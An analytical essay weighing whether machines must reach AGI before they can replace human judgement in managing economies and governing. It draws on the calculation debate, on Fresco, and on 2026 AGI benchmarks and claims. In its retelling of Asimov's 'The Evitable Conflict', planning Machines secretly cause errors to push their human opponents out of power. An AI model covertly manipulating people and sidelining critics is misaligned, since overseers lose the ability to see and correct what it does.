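# Artificial general intelligence as the threshold for machines replacing human judgement in resource management and government

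## The claim that running an economy or a government must wait for human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of human thinking. Researchers disagree about its exact definition, but they contrast it with narrow AI, which does one task or a small family of tasks, such as forecasting electricity demand or reading X-rays. The threshold claim is that machines could replace human judgement in managing resources and governing once they reach AGI, and not before. Parts of this claim appear in economics, political writing and science fiction, though seldom all together.

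Judgement here means deciding what matters, how much it matters, and what to do when no rule settles the case. A thermostat works without it, but a minister choosing between a hospital and a flood barrier needs some, even if a computer has already worked out what each would cost.

### What managing resources involves

Every economy has to determine what to make, with which inputs, and for whom. Suppose a country has a fixed amount of steel this year. It can make more tractors or more railway track. It can build the tractors with a lot of steel and little labour, or the reverse. The tractors can then go to the farms that would harvest the most, the farms in the worst trouble, or the farms that can pay. These choices depend on one another, because steel used for tractors cannot be used for track, and the harvest affects how many people can leave farming to lay track.

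Markets allocate resources through prices. When steel runs short, its price rises, buyers who can use substitutes switch to them, and mills with spare capacity produce more. Administration allocates resources through rules and instructions within an organisation. In a hospital, for example, a nurse assigns beds according to need. Central planning extends administration to a whole economy, so that one authority decides what everyone produces, with which inputs and for whom. Most countries combine these methods. Firms give orders internally and trade with each other, while the state taxes them and builds roads.

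Governing overlaps with managing resources, since a budget is a plan for using resources, but it also includes making rules that bind people who voted against them. A government therefore needs legitimacy, the right to make such rules, as well as the ability to make them well.

Economists have argued for a century about whether central planning can work. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began this calculation debate in 1920 by arguing that, without market prices for machines and materials, planners cannot tell which way of making a thing is cheaper. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could do the market's calculations themselves and then improve on the result. He later added that a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. Mises's ally Friedrich Hayek objected, in the economics blog Conversable Economist's summary, that much of the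 necessary information does not exist in advance, because firms do not know their costs and consumers do not know their choices until they act.

Lange's computer only had to solve equations. The idea that a planning machine might need something closer to a mind, and might then also govern, has a different history.

### Where the idea of machine rule comes from

Much of that history is fiction. Isaac Asimov (1950) ended *I, Robot* with "The Evitable Conflict", a story that people still cite when they write about AI; Deseret News (2026) opened an article with it. In the story, set in 2052, four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct production for 3.3 billion people, and unemployment and famine have disappeared. Nothing forces people to follow the Machines' instructions, but they do so because the instructions work.

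Then small things go wrong. Food vats stand idle at Tientsin, a Mexican canal falls two months behind, and the steel industry produces too much. Stephen Byerley, the politician who co-ordinates the world's regions, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking orders from calculators. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that each act of disobedience becomes data for the next calculation, so the Machines can allow for it in advance. She thinks the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, and only as much as needed to ease their opponents out of influential jobs.

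Asimov's text is ambiguous about whether the Machines have general intelligence. Byerley says they are "not super-brains" but collectors and analysers of data, whose work is beyond human checking only in their own field, and Calvin calls them too specialised to have a personality. Hiram Mackenzie, a regional official, gives cotton grading as an example of what they cannot do. Buyers pull a tuft from the bale, feel it, listen to it crackle and touch it with the tongue. No chemist knows exactly what they are testing, and the buyers cannot say, so there is no data to give the Machine. Philosophers call the buyers' kind of know-how tacit knowledge. By the last pages, however, Calvin credits the Machines with a grasp of "human psychology as a whole" and suggests they may be steering humanity towards cities, farming villages or anarchy, whichever would make people happiest.

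Although Calvin admits she is guessing, the Machines seem to become more general when their job changes. Asimov needs only enormous calculators to supply people with what they already want, but he needs something much more general to decide what would be good for them. This may be an accident of plotting, but it is roughly what someone who believed the threshold claim would expect.

Later novelists also imagined planned economies, but with different planners. In Kim Stanley Robinson's *2312*, quantum computers with AI control a planned economy based on Mondragon, a Spanish federation of cooperatives, and only remnants of the market persist. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1994) defended planning as potentially both more productive and more moral than the market. In the Culture, Banks's fictional galactic civilisation, humans live alongside conscious AIs,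 but computers "well below the level of potential consciousness" run the factories. The AIs regard these computers as glorified calculators. Banks thus implies that narrow AI would be enough, but does not quite say so, because consciousness and generality are different things. Banks argues much more firmly that the planned economies of the twentieth century lacked the constant and decisive participation of citizens in setting the goals.

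Other writers have proposed the idea as a practical programme. The American designer Jacque Fresco founded the Venus Project to promote a "resource-based economy". The P2P Foundation's *Resource-Based Economy* quotes a definition of this as a system that supplies goods without money, credit or barter and holds the world's resources in common. Fresco had been thinking about machine administration for decades. *Looking Forward* (Keyes and Fresco, 1969) already had a chapter on "cybernated technology", the joining of computers to production.

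In *Designing the Future*, Fresco proposed putting sensors in fields, water tables, factories and transport, and linking them through a worldwide computer network. Households would order what they wanted on a screen, and an automated inventory would pass the demand to factories, which would adjust their output. Fresco compared the arrangement to the nervous system, which sends help to an infected toe without deliberating first. Fresco wrote that such machines "can easily replace humans in government" and that they would take over decisions gradually.

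The analogy with the toe leaves out the difficulty of deciding who most deserves help. A body does not have to choose between the toe and the ear, but most of a government's work is making such choices. Fresco's account is inconsistent about who would make them. In one passage on automated construction, people still select the goals, while in another they play "less and less of a role" in decisions of any kind. The critical wiki article *The Venus Project* quotes, with some exasperation, the project's own FAQ, where the answer to the question of who decides was "No one does".

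Fresco doesn't make AGI a condition either. In *Designing the Future*, he says that much work on AI remains and expects computers eventually to write their own programs, but he doesn't say they need general intelligence before they can govern. The Venus Project went further in *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?*, declaring that most of the necessary technology was "currently available" and that sensors were what was missing. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, expected planned economies to grow over three decades because big data, with help from AI, would let planners find the market's invisible hand. In the remarks, which Conversable Economist reproduces, he didn't specify how general that AI would have to be.

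Followers of Fresco have also argued from the limits of the human mind. The Venus Project Wiki, a fan site, calls it "far too simple" for the information an advanced society produces. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) develops this complaint into a full argument, which this time depends on general intelligence.

Atreides argues that people have limited "cognitive bandwidth", while the systems they run keep growing more complex. The United States tariff schedule alone reached 4,334 pages in 2022. Officials who face more information than they can absorb have to simplify it, and they do so through cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that speed up decisions but cause systematic errors. According to Atreides, the usual remedies fail because new rules against bias add complexity, consultants have the same mental limits as the officials who hire them, and the narrow AI of 2022 handled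 probabilities without understanding anything. Atreides concludes that the work requires a mind that can expand to match the complexity of the problem.

Atreides's claim that specialists have fallen behind is easier to accept than the conclusion that AGI is needed. One of Atreides's examples is the Colorado River, from which American states have allotted themselves 15 million acre-feet of water a year since 1922, significantly more than the river carries on average. A narrow system, or a clerk with the figures, could find that mismatch by comparing the two numbers. Atreides also quotes Hayek's remark that no single mind ever possesses all the data of an economy, and uses it to show how far specialists have fallen behind before recommending a larger mind, although Hayek offered it as a reason against having a central planner.

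Atreides's position differs from the threshold claim in two further ways. *The Human Governance Problem* requires an AGI to have emotional experience, consciousness and free will as well as general ability, which is a much harder standard to meet. Atreides also considers AGI indispensable but limits it to advising, so it would analyse policy "without directly making any governing decisions". Atreides's own laboratory was preparing systems of this kind, so the argument is partly a case for a product.

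### The claim in four premises

Atreides, then, asks for AGI but leaves the decisions with people, while Fresco hands over the decisions without asking for AGI. The threshold claim combines the stronger half of each. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Distribution and policy are open-ended tasks, which nobody can fully specify in advance.
2. Only a system with human-level general ability can do such tasks.
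3. A system with that ability could do them as well as present people and institutions.
4. Whatever can do the job as well may take over the decision.

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the condition guarantees the result. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to drive but not sufficient, because the car also needs wheels. Premise 2, applied to the tasks that premise 1 describes, makes AGI necessary for replacing human judgement, and premises 3 and 4 make it sufficient. If premise 2 is false, machines might replace human judgement well before AGI. If premise 3 or premise 4 is false, the case for keeping people in charge would still hold even if AGI arrived.

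Premise 1 is plausible for a national budget, which has to cope with epidemics and wars that no one listed beforehand, but less plausible for routing lorries between warehouses. The claim could therefore be right about some parts of running an economy and wrong about others, so anyone who says that "the economy" needs AGI ought to specify which part.

Premise 2 is a strong claim because of the word "only". A single narrow system that managed an open-ended task would refute it, as would several narrow systems that managed one together.

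The standard in premise 3 is what people and institutions achieve now, which is well short of perfection. But millions of people run an economy together, through firms, markets and public offices, and a machine as able as one capable person could no more replace them than that person could. The premise therefore needs the machine to have something extra, such as great speed, many copies or access to far more data. Atreides's argument implies this too, perhaps unintentionally. If government has outgrown human minds, a merely human-level mind will not cope with it either, so the AGI Atreides wants has to be able to scale.

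Premise 4 moves from what a machine can do to what it is permitted to do, which no test of ability could establish. A surgeon who would certainly do a better job than the patient's own doctor still needs the patient's consent.

Each premise has opponents. Lange in effect denied premise 1 for the economy by treating the economy as a set of equations. Fresco comes close to denying it for government too, arguing that once society has chosen well-being and a healthy environment as its aims, "the answers become readily available". The Venus Project's confidence in existing technology also commits it to denying premise 2, at least if its machines are to handle anything open-ended.

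The opposition to premise 3 comes from Mises and Hayek. In 2023 the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela renewed their argument against what they call technosocialism, the hope that computing power will make planning work. The political scientist James Hanley applied it explicitly to Asimov's Machines in the Independent Institute's *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?* He added that politicians would tamper with the programming, and that machines they could not tamper with might have interests of their own.

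Banks and Atreides both disagree with premise 4 of the claim. Banks wanted citizens to choose the goals and help design the plans, however good the computers became. Atreides would give an advisory AGI several "cores", each holding the values of a political party's supporters, and weight each core's influence on the advice by the latest vote.

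## What artificial general intelligence means, and whether it has arrived

The threshold claim is a prediction about what happens once machines reach AGI, so it depends on how AGI is defined. Some definitions require only the mental abilities of one educated adult, while others require a machine to outperform people at most paid work. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If that was right, the predicted change should already be happening.

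### Strong AI in Searle's sense

People often use "strong AI" as another name for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the phrase in 1980, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. He argued against this claim with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. Questions in Chinese come in on slips of paper, and the person follows the rules for matching symbols to produce answers in Chinese, which readers outside take for a native speaker's. The person does everything a computer does when it runs a program but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

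Suppose the slips contain questions about how to allocate next year's steel. If the answers are as good as those of the ministry's best official, the tractors will get built whether or not anything in the room understands what a tractor is. Searle grants the room its ability from the start, so his argument can't show that a machine would do the job badly. Premises 2 and 3 of the threshold claim are about doing the job, so only ability matters to them. A lack of understanding might still count against premise 4 for someone who thinks that a being should have authority over people only if it understands what it is doing to them. Atreides, who requires an AGI to have consciousness and free will, needs either a similar argument about authority or evidence that no unconscious machine could acquire the ability.

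AI researchers mostly set consciousness aside in the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, judges a system by what it accomplishes and takes no position on how it works inside.

### From Gubrud to OpenAI's charter

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, hadn't heard of Gubrud's paper when he suggested the same phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied problems in varied settings, and learning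 to solve kinds of problems it didn't know about when it was built.

Gubrud describes a substitute for people, whereas Goertzel's book describes a versatile learner without saying how good it has to be. A system could therefore fit Goertzel's description while being worse than people at nearly everything. The threshold claim is about replacing human judgement, so it depends on something like Gubrud's description.

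Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define AGI in 2023 with a scheme called Levels of AGI. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scheme rates a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow but strong, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general but weak. A general system counts as "competent AGI" if it beats half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as "expert AGI" if it beats 90% of them.

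Both scales are continuous, and Todd accepts that any cut-off on them is arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is a natural place for one. He argues that an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do could act as an independent agent, more like an addition to the workforce. This is probably the best reason to expect a threshold, but it is too weak to support the threshold claim, because a system could be independent enough to run a water network long before it could do almost everything people do.

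The 2026 paper from Google DeepMind lists ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the share of people each system beats on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten could match at least half of the people tested, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

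That sample would be a cross-section of adults who had finished secondary school. This is an easier standard than the skilled adults of 2023, but the 2023 standard is more useful for managing resources, because an electricity company selects its grid operators for their skill. The paper profiles only imaginary systems, because good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, all of which a resource manager uses. Burnell and colleagues add that a system's behaviour in use depends on its tendencies, such as how much risk it takes, as well as its abilities.

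OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). An advantage of this definition is that employers would notice if systems met it. However, it doesn't include what the systems cost to run. Managers, judges and ministers are also a small part of the workforce, so machines could meet the definition and still be poor at governing.

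OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject such tests, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

### Scoring GPT-5 against an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most concrete of these definitions. They define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

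The tasks are often easy for people. To test on-the-spot reasoning, an examiner might ask the system to plan a fourteen-day trip through three cities that fits the available flights, or to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback of "right" or "wrong". To test long-term memory storage, the examiner might mention a grocery list and ask for it again on another day. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models.

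| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

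Adding up GPT-5's ten scores gives 57%, which would put it a bit more than halfway to AGI, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0%. The results differ because ten points for mathematics can make up for zero in memory storage when the scores are added, whereas a single zero makes the whole product zero.

GPT-5's score falls from 57% as a sum to 0% as a geometric mean only because it scored zero for memory storage. One point there would have raised the sum to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%.

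Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two. The method starts from a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. Raise each of the *n* scores *s* to the power *p*, take the ordinary average, then undo the power:

AGI(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

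Some of the detail here is weak. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working, which is the only reason the published table shows a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. With a true zero, every average from *p* = 0 downwards is zero, so half of the range contributes nothing, and the 24% mostly reflects the one missing ability. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on a separate reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to the 58% total that the paper used. One benchmark is weak support, particularly because scores on that kind of test have since changed very quickly.

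The underlying objection is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, warn that a system could score 90% and still suffer from "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. Fourati shows the same problem within the individual scores. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for reasoning, with full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, the card-sorting ability. Taking a geometric mean of the parts would cut its reasoning score from 70% to 19%.

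The right average for judging a resource manager depends on whether something else can compensate for its weaknesses. A planner that allocates steel over a year but lacks long-term memory storage would start each morning unaware that a mill broke its promises last month, and excellence at calculus would not help. A plain sum of scores hides this weakness, which supports Fourati's approach. However, someone could keep a file on each mill for the planner, as ministries have long done for ministers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and expected them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

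The stricter averages also penalise weaknesses that don't matter. A deaf economist would score close to zero for auditory processing, and so close to zero overall on a geometric mean, yet could run a steel ministry perfectly well. A sensible test for the job would set minimums only for the abilities that the job uses and that nothing else can supply, but it would no longer be a test of AGI. If such a test is the right one, a system could fall short of AGI and still be fit to allocate steel, which counts against premise 2, at least for that kind of task.

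These scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year when they published the paper in October 2025. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, writing around the time of GPT-5.4, guessed that newer models would score higher, especially on memory, but that even a perfect score might not amount to AGI because some abilities are hard to test.

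### The dispute over whether AGI exists

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They held that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, or mastery of everything people can do, since no individual person has either. This lowers the standard to one that people meet, which seems fair if the question is whether a machine belongs in the same broad category as a person.

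Todd took the opposite view, concluding that the models of early 2026 met none of four definitions of AGI: those of Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who requires an AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Todd wrote that models beat almost everyone at recalling facts but were worse than almost everyone at managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, or at running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat it. Chen's point about individuals doesn't really answer this, because most adults can do both. Todd's examples are also uncomfortably close to a resource manager's daily work.

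OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and reports differ on what the company claimed for it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, states the claim most strongly. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is quoted more loosely in Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On whether Astra would mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

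*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing the technology site The New Stack, reports that a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was also less definite about which model it was: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Brockman stated a personal belief, and OpenAI made no formal declaration. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

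On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". TechSpot noted that it was his second such announcement of the year. Nvidia sells the chips that models like Astra run on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", a response quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra couldn't.

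Walsh may well be right, but it isn't clear how much that would prove. A failure matters for the threshold claim only if the work requires the missing ability. An eight-year-old can do some things that a finance minister can't, such as turn a cartwheel or play a new video game, but a finance minister's job doesn't require them.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). These tests start with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Society found that no test is generally accepted, and that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. Nobody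 had directly evaluated it on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

In one proposal from the comparison, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said they would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence, and that critics keep changing the criteria. That complaint is reasonable against Marcus, who also helped develop the educated-adult definition, but it doesn't help Huang much, because he never set any criteria.

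The AGI Society also separates what one system can do from what a company's systems can do together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it, so the proof can't count towards Astra's own generality. The distinction matters less for managing resources, because a government wouldn't care whether one system or several did the planning.

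### What ARC-AGI-3 measured

Much of the September argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan the moves. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The scoring compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

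OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

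The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates how much this gap weakens OpenAI's claim. When OpenAI earlier turned on the same two features for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The features help a lot, but they aren't enough on their own to bring a model to 99.9%.

The gap is due to memory, on which GPT-5 had scored zero a year before. Astra does much better when other software preserves its reasoning. Astra at its highest effort setting also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels with the second harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a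 calculator. Their approach fits premise 3 better, since anyone who put Astra in charge of a budget would let it keep its notes and reasoning.

Even so, ARC Prize states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said from the start that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Their designer also decided in advance what counts as winning. A player who explores for long enough will find that out, but a health minister can't learn by exploring how many hip operations are worth one heart transplant.

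### One educated adult and a whole economy

Hendrycks and colleagues would not treat a score of 100% on the educated-adult test, whether by Astra or a successor, as a forecast of automation. Their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so it leaves out the combined knowledge of all educated people and specialised know-how that has economic value. A system with full marks would be something like a very able newcomer to every trade. If it were put in charge of steel, it would know what an educated adult knows about steel, which is far less than it would need to run a particular blast furnace.

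Running many copies of a system gets more work done, but it does not at first help with this problem, because the copies all start with the same knowledge. The millions of people who run an economy are useful largely because they know different things. The copies could learn a million different jobs, but they would need to retain what they learned over months and years. Weak memory storage therefore matters more for an economy than it does in the score, where memory storage counts for ten points out of a hundred.

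Hendrycks and colleagues call the economy-level case Replacement AI, meaning AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. OpenAI's charter definition falls somewhere between this and the educated-adult standard, because it covers most economically valuable work but does not require AI to cost less than people.

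The threshold claim is ambiguous between these definitions, and each one weakens a different premise. If AGI means a system that matches one educated adult, then premise 3, that such a system could do the work of present people and institutions, needs a good deal of argument beyond the definition. If AGI means Replacement AI, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because managing an economy is presumably among the "almost all tasks". But premise 2 then becomes very hard to believe, because it would mean that no machine could distribute electricity or draft a budget until machines could also fit a kitchen more cheaply than a carpenter.

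## What human judgement adds to prediction and calculation

People whose jobs require judgement also do a lot of forecasting and arithmetic, so it isn't obvious what would be left for them to do if machines took over those tasks.

In a hypothetical case, a manager runs a reservoir in the third year of a drought. The reservoir holds 100 units of water at the start of summer, which is less than its users want. Farms need water for irrigation, a city needs it for drinking, and salmon will need it in autumn to spawn in the river below the dam. The manager has to forecast the rain, schedule the releases, weigh crops against fish, handle situations the rules don't cover, and answer to the people who lose out.

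### Forecasting the rain and scheduling the releases

Narrow AI could do both of these jobs without general knowledge of the world, such as what a salmon is. A forecasting system estimates the chance of a dry autumn. An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan with the highest score on a stated objective, then works out how much water to release each week, allowing for evaporation and the size of the canals.

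The droughts that matter most are worse than any on record, so a system trained on the records has little to go on when they happen. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't make AGI necessary, because a physics-based weather model can simulate a drought nobody has seen and is still a narrow system. A manager whose experience covers the same forty summers would also have little to go on.

### Deciding what a salmon is worth

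The optimiser can't start until someone gives it an objective. Three economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use "judgment" for the work of supplying one. They begin with the textbook account of a decision, in which someone chooses an action *x* without knowing which state of the world *θ* will come about. A forecast *s* gives the probability of each state, *F*(*θ*|*s*), and a payoff function *u*(*x*, *θ*) gives the worth of each action in each state. The best action is the one with the highest average payoff:

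max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*)

Agrawal and colleagues ask how people come to know the payoffs, *u*, which textbooks take as given. In their terms, prediction supplies the probabilities, *F*, while judgement is the effortful process of working out *u*. In their example of card fraud, a bank needs to know the probability that a payment is fraudulent, but also how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with covering a fraudulent purchase.

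Suppose the city gets 30 units of water whatever happens, and the manager has two ways to divide the other 70. The forecast gives a 70% chance of a dry autumn. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Farm plan | River plan |
|---|---|---|
| Units for farms / river | 50 / 20 | 30 / 40 |
| Value of crops saved | $41 million | $30 million |
| Salmon surviving a dry autumn | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Salmon surviving a wet autumn | 8,000 | 10,000 |
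| Expected salmon | 3,800 | 9,300 |
| **Total at $1,000 a salmon** | **$44.8 million** | $39.3 million |
| **Total at $3,000 a salmon** | $52.4 million | **$57.9 million** |

The river plan costs $11 million in crops and saves an expected 5,500 salmon, or $2,000 per salmon. A manager who values a salmon at $1,000 should therefore choose the farm plan, and one who values it at $3,000 should choose the river plan, even though both have the same forecast and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

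The weights also determine how useful the forecast is. At $1,000 a salmon, the farm plan is better even if a dry autumn is certain, because the river plan can save at most 7,000 fish, worth $7 million. A manager using that value could ignore the forecast. At $3,000 a salmon, the river plan is better only if the chance of a dry autumn is above one in three, so a better forecast might change the decision.

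In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a perfect forecast is worth nothing without judgement. Suppose a manager has to divide a region's water, and repeating last year's division is worth 10 in any weather. A new division would be worth 16 in weather where it serves people well and 0 where it serves them badly. The manager hasn't yet worked out whether it would serve them well in wet years or in dry years, and puts even odds on it for each. The new division is then worth 8 on average, so the manager repeats the old one. Knowing for certain that the autumn will be dry doesn't help, because the odds for dry years are still even.

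Judgement without a forecast does help a little. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the new division turns out to be better in both a quarter of the time, and the average payoff rises to 11.5. With both, the manager thinks only about the weather that is coming, switches half the time and averages 13. (These figures treat judgement as free. In the full model it takes time, which lowers them.)

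Agrawal and colleagues assume that a machine can't supply the weights. Their model explicitly reserves judgement for humans, on the grounds that AI had no way to work out people's payoffs beyond some rudimentary experiments. This was a reasonable simplification for a paper about the falling cost of prediction, but it isn't evidence that machines can't exercise judgement.

A machine can learn something about people's weights from their choices. If the manager chose the river plan in an earlier year with the same figures, the choice implies a value of at least $2,000 a salmon. A few dozen such choices would reduce the range of possible values, and a narrow statistical program could do the estimating. However, the earlier choices may reflect fear of being sued by the farmers more than any view about fish. The farmers' weights will also differ from the anglers', and somebody has to decide how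 much each group's weights count. That decision is much harder when the goal is for a whole economy.

Even a perfect estimate of how much weight people give to competing goals wouldn't give a machine the right to set those weights. A polling company may know exactly how a town would vote on a by-law, but it has no authority to pass it.

Handing a decision to a machine does not show that the machine is good at making it. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. For example, a water board may stop consulting its manager just to save the manager's time.

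### Noticing that the plan no longer fits the world

In August, a toxic algal bloom spreads across the top of the reservoir, where the city draws its water. The schedule still shows 30 units for the city, which is correct as a volume, but the water is undrinkable. The water at the bottom is clean, but the salmon need it because it is cold, and no rule establishes who has first claim to it.

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, with judgement, which he describes as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Part of judgement is what Smith calls deferring. Keer (2022) explains in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* that a judging system knows that when its representation fails to match the world, the world takes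 precedence.

Smith gives the example of a computer told to copy a file to a USB stick. If someone swaps the stick at the last moment, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it identifies the stick only as "what is in the drive". Similarly, an optimiser told to send 30 units of "city water" will keep sending 30 units of whatever is at the intake.

A water-quality alarm would fix this problem, but only because someone had thought of algae. The next surprise might be a landslide or a bankrupt pumping company. Premise 2 of the threshold claim, that only a system with human-level general ability can do open-ended tasks, looks most plausible for surprises like these. Handling them requires broad knowledge of dams, public health and local law, and enough sense to see which has become relevant. But that is still much less than everything an educated adult can do.

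Smith thought that a system needs more than broad knowledge and has to care about the difference between being right and being wrong. He thought existing computers "don't give a damn", a phrase the AI researcher Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). Mitchell thinks this is still true of today's chatbots, which talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes a language model's judgement as merely a prediction of which words are likely to come next.

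But, as with Searle's Chinese room, how a model produces its answers doesn't settle how good they are. Given the laboratory report on the algae, a current model would very probably warn that the city can't drink the water. A harder test, and one closer to what Smith had in mind, is whether it would look for a report that nobody had sent. If caring makes the difference there, people should miss such reports less often than machines do.

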